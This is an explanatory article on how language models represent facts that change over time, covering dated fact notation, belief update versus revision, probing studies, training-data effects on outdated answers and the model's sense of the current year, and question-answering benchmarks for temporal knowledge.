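# How language models represent changing facts about entities

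## What it takes to know that a fact has changed

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the next fragment of text well. The weights come to hold many facts about people, places and organisations. A model's stored knowledge is whatever it can answer from its weights alone, without a search engine or a supplied document. The training text thins out around a date called the training cutoff. After that date, people still die, leave office and change employers, and companies and provinces still merge, split and take new names. The model cannot have stored these later changes. Changes from before the cutoff cause a less obvious problem, because the training text contains both the old fact and the new one, often written years apart and each in the present tense.

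For example, the papacy changed hands in 2025. Pope Francis died on 21 April. A conclave, the closed meeting in which cardinals elect a pope, began on 7 May and chose Cardinal Robert Prevost the next day, according to the Holy See's *Biography of the Holy Father Leo XIV*. Prevost took the name Leo XIV.

Francis's life status (whether a person is alive or dead at a given date) changed from alive to dead. The office was vacant for 17 days and then had a new holder. The words "the pope" came to refer to a different man, so the pope's birthplace was Buenos Aires in March and Chicago in June, although neither man's birthplace had changed. On 1 May, the correct answer to "Who is the pope?", a question that chatbots have got wrong, was that there was no pope.

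Plenty stayed as it was. Francis's birthplace is still Buenos Aires, and the pope in 2020 is still Francis.

Some changes can be inferred only by someone who knows the institution's rules. While the papacy is vacant, the College of Cardinals governs the Church, but only in ordinary or urgent matters, as the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales explains in *What happens after the Pope dies?*. A pope's death also ends the terms of the heads of the Vatican's departments, with a few exceptions. Prevost had headed the department for bishops since January 2023, so his term ended when Francis died, 17 days before the conclave elected him pope.

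### Writing a fact with its dates

A fact that can change needs five parts: (subject, relation, object, start, end). The time from start to end is the fact's validity interval. A state change is an event after which something true of an entity stops being true, so it ends at least one validity interval and often starts another.

| Subject | Relation | Object | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francis | birthplace | Buenos Aires | his birth | cannot end |
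| Francis | life status | alive | his birth | 21 April 2025 |
| Francis | life status | dead | 21 April 2025 | cannot end |
| papacy | holder | Francis | 13 March 2013 | 21 April 2025 |
| papacy | holder | nobody | 21 April 2025 | 8 May 2025 |
| papacy | holder | Leo XIV | 8 May 2025 | open |

An object is the right answer for time *t* when start ≤ *t* < end. An answer is outdated if its interval ended before the time asked about. For example, "Francis" is outdated for June 2025 but correct for June 2020.

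Real dates are less clear-cut than those in the table. The Holy See's entry *Francis* gives both his election on 13 March 2013 and his inauguration on 19 March as the start of his pontificate. Leo XIV was elected on 8 May 2025 and inaugurated on 18 May, and counting from the inauguration gives a vacancy of 27 days. Even the exact day can be too coarse. Francis died on the morning of 21 April, as Gera and Winfield (2025) reported in *What to know about the death of Pope Francis*, so "Francis" and "nobody" are each the right answer to who was pope for part of that day.

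A blank end date is even more ambiguous. The Holy See's entry *Leo XIV* has a start date but no end date. Because the page is official and current, this means he is still pope. In an old copy of the page, the blank would mean only that he was still pope when the copy was made. A model's stored knowledge is much more like the old copy.

Wikidata, a volunteer-edited knowledge base, uses nearly this notation. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, write a statement as a subject, a property and a value, followed by any number of qualifiers. Their example is the actor George C. Scott's marriage to Colleen Dewhurst, from 1960 until their divorce in 1965. The two married again in 1967, which takes a second statement with its own dates. At the start of 2025, about 20% of Wikidata's 1.6 billion statements had a qualifier. Probably only a small part of these have dates,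 since more than half give an author's position in a list of authors. So even in a database designed to record dates, most statements have none, though many don't need them.

### Kinds of change

Death is permanent, which makes it unusually easy to reason about. Someone who died in 2025 is dead in every later year, so a correct report of a death stays correct, whereas a report that someone is alive becomes outdated when they die.

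An office can stand empty between holders, and a past holder can return, as Grover Cleveland did in 1893 after leaving the US presidency in 1889. A term can also end without the holder dying. Francis was elected after Benedict XVI resigned, as the Holy See's biography of Francis notes, and a rule that inferred "dead" from "no longer pope" would have marked Benedict as dead years before he died.

Other relations end with no successor. A person can divorce and not remarry, and a company can close. The correct current answer is then "nobody", but a system that always produces a name will tend to produce the most recent one.

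Mergers, splits and renamings are harder because they change the subject of a fact, not just its object. Since Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, anyone who asks about Mobil's current chief executive is assuming a form of the company that no longer exists. Who's On First, an open gazetteer of the world's places, describes a split in which Chinatown, North Beach and Jackson Square replaced one earlier place, so a fact about the old place may apply to one of the three, all of them or none. Renaming is less disruptive. Jorge Mario Bergoglio and Pope Francis are the same man, so whatever is true of him under one name is true under the other.

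Wikidata covers several of these kinds with a single property, *end time (P582)*, which marks when an entity stops existing or when a statement stops being true. Editors can find it under "left office", "divorced" or "dissolved". This makes data entry convenient, but anyone drawing inferences still has to know which kind of ending it was.

English packs a closed interval into one word, "former". Saba, in *Language, logic and ontology*, points out that the word does not combine with a noun as "red" does. A red apple is a thing that is red and is an apple, but a former senator is not a thing that is former and is a senator. His definition, slightly rearranged, is:

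Former-P(*x*) if and only if there is a time *t* < now with P(*x*, *t*), and not P(*x*, now).

*x* is a former P if *x* was a P and is not one now. This definition correctly counts Grover Cleveland as a former president in 1890, between his two terms, but not in 1894, during his second. It also counts Pope Francis as a former pope, although English speakers call him the late pope; ordinary usage seems to require that something other than death ended the tenure. Because the definition includes "now", applying it requires a date. Researchers have tested language models on the word "former".

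### Four abilities that can fail separately

To answer well about a changed fact, a model first has to store each version of it. A model whose training text ends in March 2025 has no information about Leo XIV's election and cannot work it out from the facts it does store.

To know that a fact has changed, a model needs both versions and the order in which they were true. A model could store "Francis is the pope" and "Leo XIV is the pope" with nothing to mark which came later. Its answer would then have to depend on something else, such as how often each statement appeared in training, and twelve years of articles about Francis would strongly favor the outdated one.

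Detecting that a fact has changed also requires the present date. A model's weights stay the same after release, so they can't track the passage of time. The date has to come from outside, for instance from a date cue, which is any wording in the prompt that fixes the time asked about ("In 2020", "As of 2024"). Without the date, a model that has stored the whole sequence of popes in the right order still cannot determine whether the last one it stored is the current one.

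The last ability is working out what follows from the change. Someone who has learned of Leo XIV's election should also change their answer to "In which city was the pope born?" but not to "In which city was Francis born?" They can go wrong by missing a consequence or by changing an answer that the new fact doesn't affect.

A model that answers "Francis" to "Who is the pope?" might never have stored the election of his successor, or it might have stored it but interpreted the question as being about 2024. A test with only this question cannot distinguish the two cases.

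### When the world changes and when the belief was wrong

Logicians and database researchers studied a version of this problem long before language models existed. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) distinguishes two operations. Belief update changes a set of beliefs because the world has changed, and one of the paper's examples is a database command to raise Joe's salary by 5%. Belief revision incorporates new information about a world that has stayed the same. According to *Belief revision and rational inference* (Freund and Lehmann, 1994), the standard rules for revision, called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, assume that the agent's knowledge changes but the world does not.

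Suppose someone believes that Francis is pope and then learns of Leo XIV's election. The old belief was right until 21 April 2025, when Francis died, and the person should keep it as a belief about the time before then. Now suppose someone believes that Francis was born in Rome and learns that he was born in Buenos Aires. That belief was never right, and the person should drop it for every date. Someone who confuses updating a belief with correcting one will either deny that Francis was pope in 2020 or conclude that his birthplace used to be Rome.

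Careful databases distinguish values that used to be correct from values that never were. In Wikidata, the current value gets the preferred rank, which queries return by default. A correct past value, such as an office someone once held, gets the normal rank, and errors get the deprecated rank. *Weaker logical status claims in Wikidata* (Di Pasquale, Vitali and colleagues, 2024) notes that the database allows conflicting values to coexist and provides ways to organise them. Who's On First uses a cessation date for a place that ended and a deprecation date for a record that was never right. But its editors are supposed to use deprecation by default and cessation only where there is a hard end date, so a place that faded out at some unknown time can end up deprecated as if it were an error.

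The two operations can lead to different conclusions from the same new fact. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives an example with two rooms, A and B. Each room's light comes on when something moves inside and stays on until someone switches it off by hand. An observer outside believes that the lights are either both on or both off.

- The observer is sure that nobody has entered, and sees a photograph of room B with its light on. This is revision. The photograph rules out "both off", so both lights are on.
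- The observer sees a robot enter room B. This is update. If both lights were on, they still are. If both were off, the light in B has just come on and A is still dark. The observer can say nothing definite about A.

Belief revision discards the possibilities that conflict with new information, while belief update changes each possibility as little as needed to fit that information.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how deep the difference between revision and update goes. Bonanno shows that the AGM rules for revision are formally a stronger version of one form of Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for update, and agrees with earlier work that the two are much the same for a fixed starting set of beliefs. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern attribute much of the difference to the language in which beliefs are expressed. The truth value of "The block is on the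 table" can change, but adding a time, as in "At time 0 the block is on the table", fixes it. When they replace each proposition *p* with propositions of the form "*p* is true at time *m*", one for each *m*, a system that performed update behaves almost exactly like one that performs revision.

That amounts to adding a start and an end to a fact, and it clarifies what goes wrong when news arrives late. For example, a traveller who has been out of contact since March 2025 and returns in June holds a series of dated beliefs, including that Francis is pope on 1 April, on 1 May and on 1 June. When she learns of the death and the election, she should revise her beliefs about May and June, which were false all along, and keep her belief about April, which was true. A model with a cutoff in March 2025 that names Francis as pope in 2026 is in the same position, because it has extended an open interval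 past the date it closed.

Friedman and Halpern also found a fault in update as Katsuno and Mendelzon defined it. A woman parks her car with a full tank, goes indoors, and comes out to find the car where she left it. A little later, she notices that the tank is no longer full. Perhaps her husband drove the car while she was inside. But update works only from her current beliefs and cannot correct her beliefs about the past, so it puts the loss of fuel as late as possible, in the last few moments. The equivalent mistake about the papacy would be to date Leo XIV's election to the day one heard of it.

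Death is a special case in their framework. If an agent thinks that Mr. Bond may be dead and then sees him alive, no change in the world can explain this, since the dead don't come back to life. The agent has to drop the possibility that he had died. Seeing someone back in an office is different, because the person may simply have returned. So whether a surprising report calls for update or revision depends partly on the kind of fact it concerns.

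Their formal comparison also assumes an agent that always knows what time it is and never forgets an observation. A language model working from its weights meets neither condition.

### Looking inside a model

The main evidence about how models handle all this comes from their internal numbers, and a few terms are enough to follow it. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "pope" is probably one token, and "Bergoglio" several. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to thousands, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer computes something and adds it to the vectors. The running total for a token is that token's residual stream:

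vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output.

Each layer adds to a token's vector, so a late layer can still use what an early layer added at "Francis". After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention heads move information between tokens. In "In 2010, the name of the pope was", a head might copy part of the vector at "2010" to "was". MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one token's vector at a time. At the last token of "Bergoglio", an MLP might add information to the vector that later layers can use to produce "Argentina".

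A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some property from a language model's internal vectors. To probe for whether a person is alive, the researcher could run a thousand names through a model, save the vector *x* at the end of each name, label each person dead or alive, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·x + b* is high for the dead and low for the living. The researcher would then judge the probe by how well it classifies names left out of training.

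AUROC, a common measure of success, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. If three dead people score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two living people score 0.6 and 0.2, the dead person scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one dead and one living person. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

Activation patching tests whether a model's internal activations affect its output. A researcher runs a model on "In 2010, the name of the pope was" and then on the same sentence with 2020. The right answers are Benedict and Francis. She then repeats the 2020 run, replacing the vector at the year in one layer with the corresponding vector from the 2010 run. If the answer changes from Francis to Benedict, something in that vector affects which pope the model names.

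A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't know that a fact has changed, because training teaches the probe to use whatever separates the researcher's labels. People born in the 1850s are dead, so a probe for "dead" may be detecting the century of birth; a fairer test would compare dead and living people born around the same time. Even if the vector does carry life status, later layers may not use it. A probe could reach an AUROC of 0.95 on a model that still describes dead people in the present tense. To find out whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to change it, for instance by shifting the vector only along the probe's direction *w*, and then check whether "is" becomes "was".

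## What training text teaches about old facts, new facts and the present year

Probing can reveal only what a model learned in training. Ordinary web text has many sentences about who holds an office but few that give a date. Pages written before a change often stay online long after it.

### How several versions end up in one model

At each training step, the program computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely in similar contexts. This procedure has no mechanism for removing an old fact when a new one appears. If three quarters of the sentences beginning "The chief executive of Harlow Mills is" continue with one name and a quarter with another, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives the names probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

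The company Harlow Mills and all the counts that follow are invented. Ruiz was its chief executive from 2012 to the end of 2022, and Cole has held the job since. Each year, 100 new web pages name the chief executive in the present tense and then stay online unchanged. A developer combines three crawls (sweeps that download copies of web pages), made at the end of 2021, 2022 and 2023, and keeps every copy.

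| Pages written in | Name on the page | New pages | Crawls that include them | Copies in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2021 | Ruiz | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 2022 | Ruiz | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 2023 | Cole | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Cole has 100 of the 3,300 mentions, or 3%. Removing the repeated pages would raise his share to only 8% (100 of 1,200), and he would still need eleven years in the job to have as many mentions as Ruiz. A model that matched these proportions would complete the undated sentence with "Ruiz".

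Dates could separate the two names. Suppose 4 of the 100 pages about Cole begin "In 2023", and no page pairs Ruiz with that year. A model could then learn to answer "Cole" when the question mentions 2023 and "Ruiz" when it mentions no year. Four in a hundred is about right for news. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra et al., 2021) reports that around 3.9% of sentences in its training articles named a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1% named the year of publication.

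When an appointment makes news, real text can state the order of the two holders outright, as in "Cole replaces Ruiz". People also update old pages and publish more each year, so Dhingra and colleagues expected web corpora to contain more recent text than old text. Developers can't easily check this by sorting pages by age, because a crawl records when it collected a page, not when the page was written. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves During Pretraining?* that each year's crawl also contains older pages.

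### Stated and effective cutoffs

Old text can heavily outnumber new text, at least for Wikipedia. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly copies of about 5,000 of the most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured several models' perplexity on each month's copies. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token, so it is low when a model predicts a text well. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

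Models trained on the Pile, an open dataset, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, which is also the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. RedPajama included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model trained on it best fitted the mid-2019 versions of the articles.

Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls, where even a 2023 crawl contains versions of articles going back to 2016. Developers use deduplication software to remove repeats, but it misses many, including a pair of documents in a widely used dataset that differed only in white space. The makers of another model, Falcon-RW, excluded wikipedia.org, but the model still fitted the Wikipedia of around January 2020 best, because other sites carry copies.

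A model's stated cutoff is the date of the newest text in its corpus, but most of its training text on a subject may be years older. The effective cutoff is an average over thousands of articles, so it does not show which version of any one fact the model will give.

### How far anyone has tested the frequency explanation

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) measured a slight preference for older answers, in 53% to 54% of the cases in which a model could also produce the newer fact. This may be because old facts have more mentions in training text, but the cause is less well established than the preference.

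*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) assumes, without testing it, that a president's popularity in the corpus can skew who counts as "current".

Cheng and colleagues come closest to an experiment by comparing two versions of the Pythia family of models, one trained on the full Pile and the other on a deduplicated Pile. The full Pile deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. The version trained without the extra copies had an earlier and less sharp effective cutoff, so the number of copies affected which period's text the model fitted best. The comparison concerns whole articles and doesn't show that the model's answers changed.

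A model that Dhingra and colleagues trained without dates often gave the more common or newsworthy name, whatever year the question was about. It named Michael Bloomberg as head of New York City's government in 2016, more than two years after he left, and Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, five years too early. In five of the ten errors they print, the wrong answer comes from a later year than the question. Ten hand-picked examples can't establish a rate, but they fit a preference for prominent names better than a preference for older ones. People who hold a post for a long time tend to be prominent, so the two preferences would often produce the same answer.

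Counting mentions is also difficult. Su and colleagues note that searches for exact wording miss passages that express the same knowledge differently. For most commercial models, outsiders can't search the training text. *Set the Clock* (2024), which found that models' answers to undated questions came from scattered years, notes that it is also hard to determine exactly when a piece of knowledge changed.

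None of these studies ran a direct test, which would mean training otherwise identical models on the same facts, varying only the number of old and new mentions, and asking them undated questions.

### Putting the date into the training text

If the problem is that sentences lack dates, developers could add them. Dhingra and colleagues tried this in 2021 with T5, a Google model that fills in blanks. They built a test set, TempLAMA, from Wikidata facts with start or end dates. It has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries covering nine relations, such as employer, sports team and head of government, with a separate query for each year from 2010 to 2020. The answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019.

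"Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases" compares three ways of continuing to train T5 on news from 2010 to 2018. The Uniform model was trained on the articles in shuffled order, without dates. The Temporal model was trained on the same articles, each prefixed with its year of publication, such as "year: 2014". The Yearly system was nine separate models, one for each year. All of the models were also trained on a small number of TempLAMA queries, about subjects not in the test set, to learn the format.

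The score was F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the right one.

| Training | 2010–18 | 2019–20 (after the training text) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 28.1 | 19.8 | 26.6 |
| Yearly | 28.5 | 21.8 | 27.3 |
| Temporal | 29.6 | 22.2 | 28.2 |

The prefix added only 1.6 points overall, with no improvement in the smallest model and 2.1 points in the largest, which had 11 billion weights. The gain for 2019–20 came from the Temporal model being better at carrying unchanged facts forward, since no model predicted the changes correctly.

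The Uniform model did better than the yearly models on answers that stayed true for a long time and worse on answers that lasted less than five years. Dhingra and colleagues call this averaging, where conflicting sentences from different years leave the model with low confidence in any of the correct answers. The yearly models did badly on years other than their own, especially later ones. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in recent web corpora, where performance drops more when models are trained on past text and tested on future text than the reverse.

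Training with dates also reduced the computation needed for updates. When trained further on news from 2019, the Uniform model improved on that year but got worse on earlier ones. After 10,000 extra steps on an equal mix of old and new articles, the Temporal model matched one retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps, with little loss on earlier years.

A publication date only roughly indicates when a fact was true, because a 2018 article may discuss 1998. Still, the prefix gave an approximate date to the 96% of sentences that contained no date.

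### Training in date order

Developers usually shuffle their training text, but they can instead order it from oldest to newest, so that the model trains on the latest version of a fact last.

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, tried this at a realistic scale. They trained two models with 6 billion weights, each on 2.5 trillion tokens of web text, one with the text shuffled and one with it in the order of the crawls. To test the models, they built KairosQA from 7,167 subject–relation pairs whose answers change over time. Each question names a year, and the wrong options are mostly answers that were right for the same subject in nearby years. This makes the test hard. Even with two options, the date-ordered model answered only about 58% of questions about 2024 correctly.

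The shuffled model's accuracy peaked on facts from 2015 and 2020 and fell nearly to chance for 2024, although its training text ran to 2024. Its earlier checkpoints showed almost the same pattern, so more training didn't help. The date-ordered model was saved at the end of each year's text, and each saved version was most accurate on facts from the year before its text ended. The date-ordered model matched the shuffled model on general language tests but had lost some accuracy on older facts.

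The shuffled text covered 2020 to 2024 and the ordered text covered 2018 to 2025, which weakens the comparison, as Fabre and colleagues partly acknowledge. They argue that the extra early text was of lower quality and gave no advantage. The extra year at the end seems more of a concern, since pages collected in 2025 presumably contain a good deal about 2024, but it can't explain why each of the earlier checkpoints peaked near its own end date. They suggest that shuffling favours older facts because crawls repeat those facts more often, but they didn't test this.

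A more controlled experiment shows how the order of training text affects what a model learns. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, generated biographies of 25,000 fictional people, with records from 2000 to 2024. Birthdays never changed, fields of study changed a few times, and employers changed more often. Small models trained on the records in date order were accurate about the latest period and quickly forgot earlier ones. Models trained on the same records in shuffled order, with a year at the start of each record, were accurate about every period.

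The reason lies in how much the year helps with prediction. Let *I* be the person and attribute, *Y* the year and *V* the value. The most that a model can reduce its average penalty by using the year is

penalty without the year − penalty with the year = MI(*V*; *Y* | *I*),

the mutual information between value and year once the person and attribute are known. In a run of Harlow Mills pages from 2023, every page names Cole, so the year adds nothing and the quantity is zero. In a shuffled batch, Ruiz and Cole appear side by side and only the year separates them. Date order therefore gives a model little reason to learn which year goes with which value. It learns the latest value well and the history badly.

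Zhao and Zhu got both by shuffling the older records and ordering only the recent ones. They applied a similar recipe to Gemma-2-9B, which Google had already trained, and its accuracy on undated questions about current values rose from 42% to 98%. Some of that gain may come simply from extra training on the relevant records. Among the models trained from scratch, those trained in date order also needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a changed or new fact.

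Other developers order training text by date to keep later knowledge out of a model. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) starts with text up to December 1999 and adds later text in stages. *TiMoE* (2025) trains a separate model on each slice of time and, for a question about a given year, switches off the models trained on newer text. This cut answers from the wrong period by roughly 15%, although its slices are also based on when the text was collected.

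Models also retain information about the order of their training data. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model trained on six sets of entities in turn. A linear probe could distinguish entities in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy for synthetic data. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. In principle, this information could help a model tell old facts from new ones, but in a shuffled corpus the training order is unrelated to the order of events.

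### Two current years

To pick the current holder, a model also needs the present date. Verb tense is a clue to that date, since people write "there was" about 1960 and "there will be" about 2060. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses this clue to separate two things that "the current year" can mean for a model.

The associative current year comes from verb tense. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1950 there", "In 1951 there" and so on, and read off the probabilities of five next words. For each year *y*:

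- past(*y*) = P(was) + P(were)
- future(*y*) = P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

The associative current year is the first year *y* for which past(*y*) < future(*y*). The present and future tenses share a group because English often uses the same form for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

A model's declarative current year is the year it outputs when asked for the current year. It is the average of the years in the model's responses to ten prompts, such as "Write a story about the current year", rounded to a whole number.

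Across 13 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the associative year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. A version that added the month reduced this to 0.75 years, but it put OLMo2-7B five years too late. van Adrichem and colleagues compare their result with an average error of 2.71 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues. That comparison is a little unfair, because the perplexity method estimates which version of Wikipedia a model fits best, and Cheng and colleagues' original finding was that this date differs from the stated cutoff. The two measures also give different dates for OLMo2-7B, which fits the Wikipedia of September 2018 best but uses verb tenses as if the present were 2024.

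Old pages seem to pull a model toward outdated facts, but not toward outdated verb tenses. A likely reason is that old pages don't compete with new ones to determine the tense. Every page about Ruiz lowers Cole's share of the mentions, but a page about what happened in 2015 has little effect on which verb follows "In 2023 there".

OLMo2's developers published its training text, so van Adrichem and colleagues could compare the model with that text. The model was trained first on a large body of web text and then on a smaller, curated mix. The researchers counted how often each year appeared with each tense in samples from both.

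| Source of the estimate | After or in stage 1 | After or in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase "In [year] there" plus a verb | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of year and verb in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The associative year stayed fairly stable within each stage and shifted at the boundary between them. The models ended up close to the counts from the second stage, which was smaller but came last. Like the experiments on date order, this suggests that later training text can outweigh a larger amount of earlier text.

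The declarative year, the one a model gives as the present year, has a different origin. Before instruction training, OLMo2's answers ranged from 2011 to 2016 depending on model size and training stage, with only about 5% confidence, and often varied from prompt to prompt. After fine-tuning on example instructions and replies, both sizes answered 2023 to every prompt, with 50% to 60% confidence. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with all years removed from the examples, the 1B model consistently answered 2021. When they instead shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, its answer shifted by almost exactly that amount. So learning to follow instructions makes the answer consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year the model gives.

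The associative year and the declarative year also seem to depend on different internal processes. For the associative year, van Adrichem and colleagues used a form of activation patching that replaces a vector's value along one learned direction. In OLMo2-7B, taking that value from a prompt with a different year changed the verb's tense to match that year. This worked across layers 4 to 22 at the last token of the year. Patching along a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, the share in which the tense should not have changed. For the declarative year, they disabled parts of the model in turn and found no consistent location. The parts that mattered varied between prompts such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", and the most influential token was often the first one. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since the model is given a year and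 must produce a verb in one, but must produce a year in the other.

### Changing the year a model works from

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested three ways a developer might update both years together, using versions of OLMo2-1B. The first was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, reading "The current year is [target year]". The second was the fine-tuning with shifted years. The third was knowledge editing, using an existing method called ROME to change the stated year and another called MEMIT to change the links between years and tenses.

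| Method | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, 351 target years | exact in 94.6% | exact in 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years, 8 targets | within one year for all | exact for one |
| ROME edit of the stated year, 8 targets | exact for all | stayed at 2020–2023 |
| MEMIT edit of year–tense links, 8 targets | stayed at 2022–2023 | within six years for all |

The 94.6% is for a model fine-tuned with a system prompt that included the year. Without that preparation, the figure was 50.7%. The target years ran from 1900 to 2250, but under prompting the associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030. Fine-tuning could move it somewhat further, to 2040 for a target of 2041 and 2050 for a target of 2058, but for a target of 2223 it was 2022.

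Larger and newer models do better, though not reliably. Qwen3.5-27B stated the prompted year every time and matched its verb tenses to that exact year for 53.3% of targets. Every other model tested was below 40%. Qwen3.5-9B also stated the right year every time but matched its tenses for only 1.1% of targets, so a model that states the year correctly may still choose its verbs as if it were some other year. Exact matching is a strict standard, though, and many of the target years are far from any date a real user would supply.

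A model can place the present in a recent year and still give outdated answers about who holds an office. Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked OLMo2 for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the latest Olympic host city or US president. The base models, whose verb tenses put the present at 2023 or 2024, gave an answer that was current for 2023 in 4% of cases and a real but older one in 81%, even though an answer counted as current if it was right on just one day of 2023.

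The word "current" does little to fix this. In a page from 2015, "the current chief executive" is Ruiz, and in a page from 2023 it is Cole, so the word appears with every holder, most often the one with the most pages. Telling the model what year it is also helps little unless the model has linked Cole with that year. When a question includes an explicit date, the model can at least draw on the few dated sentences.

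## How question-answering tests measure knowledge of changing facts

Most of the evidence about outdated answers comes from asking a model questions whose right answers have changed and comparing its replies with a dated list of answers. The scores depend heavily on how researchers draw up that list and what they count as an error.

TimeQA and SituatedQA, both from 2021, contain questions whose answers depend on a date. TimeQA's questions name a period and come with Wikipedia text to read, while the answers in SituatedQA can vary with when or where the question is asked. FreshQA, from 2023, sorts questions by whether their answers change quickly, slowly or never, and includes some with a false premise. Its answers are still being revised. Models without web search did badly on the fast-changing questions, and search closed most of the gap.

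### Building the question and the answer key

The correct answers usually come from Wikidata, because it stores past values with their dates. To test whether a model knows which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024), in *DyKnow*, retrieve his full list of clubs at the time of testing, so they can update the answer key for each round. Wikidata's entries still need checking. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found that some players' Wikidata histories were muddled because of loans between football clubs. They took the dates for those players from a sports site instead and updated other entries by hand from Wikipedia.

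Researchers can also look for changes by comparing successive copies of a source. *TemporalWiki* (2022) does this with Wikipedia and Wikidata, and warns that not every edit reflects a change in the world. *Carpe Diem* (2023) sorts Wikipedia edits into recent news, additions or corrections, and grammar fixes. A test that treated a corrected birthplace as a change in the world would label the old answer "outdated" even though that answer was never right.

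A third approach starts from dated documents. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces evolveQA, a test built from announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services (AWS and Azure) and the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, grouped passages about the same detail, such as how far back a service keeps data, then wrote a question about that detail and extracted an answer from each dated document. These facts are much more obscure than the names of presidents, which models see so often in training that they may do unusually well on them. However, the answer key is less reliable. When people checked 100 of the items, the detail had changed in 94% of them and the answer was right in a little over 91%.

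The question then needs a date, which can be explicit ("on 11 July 2007") or implied by another event, as in EvolveBench's question about which basketball team Kobe Bryant played for when George W. Bush was president. Zhu and colleagues leave out events that happened twice, such as Donald Trump's presidency, because such events don't identify a single period. DyKnow's questions are undated and in the present tense, so the correct answer is whatever is true now.

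Finally, the marking has to allow for aliases. A program that looks for "Manchester United F.C." would reject "Man United". Researchers can list every accepted name, or have another model judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Nakshatri and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and found it about 96% accurate. Accepting too many names is also a mistake. "ExxonMobil" is not an alias of "Mobil", and an answer key that treated it as one would not distinguish answers from before and after the merger.

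### Marking one answer

DyKnow lists Ronaldo's clubs as Real Madrid from 2009 to 2018, Juventus from 2018 to 2021, Manchester United from 2021 to 2022 and Al-Nassr from 2023. The same answer can be right or wrong depending on the date in the question and on which entries the researcher counts as correct.

| Reply | No date in the question, full key from December 2023 | "In 2019" in the question | No date in the question, key cut off at June 2022 |
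|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Nassr | correct | wrong, from a later period | not in the key |
| Manchester United | outdated | wrong, from a later period | correct |
| Juventus | outdated | correct | outdated |
| Los Angeles Lakers | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |

Mousavi and colleagues use the scheme in the first column, but they ask each question in three wordings and keep the best result. If a model replied "Juventus", "Lakers" and "Manchester United", they would mark the fact as outdated. If just one reply were "Al-Nassr", they would mark it as correct. This scoring is generous, since a user who asks once might well get one of the other two answers.

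One study tested 24 models on 130 facts about heads of state and government, athletes' teams and the leaders of large organisations. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 gave 80% correct, 13% outdated and 7% irrelevant answers. GPT-2, from 2019, gave 26% correct, 42% outdated and 32% irrelevant answers.

Tests need to count outdated answers separately from other wrong answers because models with the same accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Bloom and OLMo 7B, two of the weaker models, were each correct on 35% of the facts. But 49% of Bloom's answers were outdated and 16% were irrelevant, meaning they had never been correct, compared with 36% and 29% for OLMo. Bloom had apparently learned some version of more of the facts, so more recent training text might help it more than OLMo.

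The last column of the table is closer to evolveQA. Nakshatri and colleagues discard every document dated after a model's stated cutoff, so a model is penalized only for changes it had some chance to learn. evolveQA therefore measures how often a model gives the newest answer that its training text could have contained, whereas DyKnow measures how often the model's answer is correct today.

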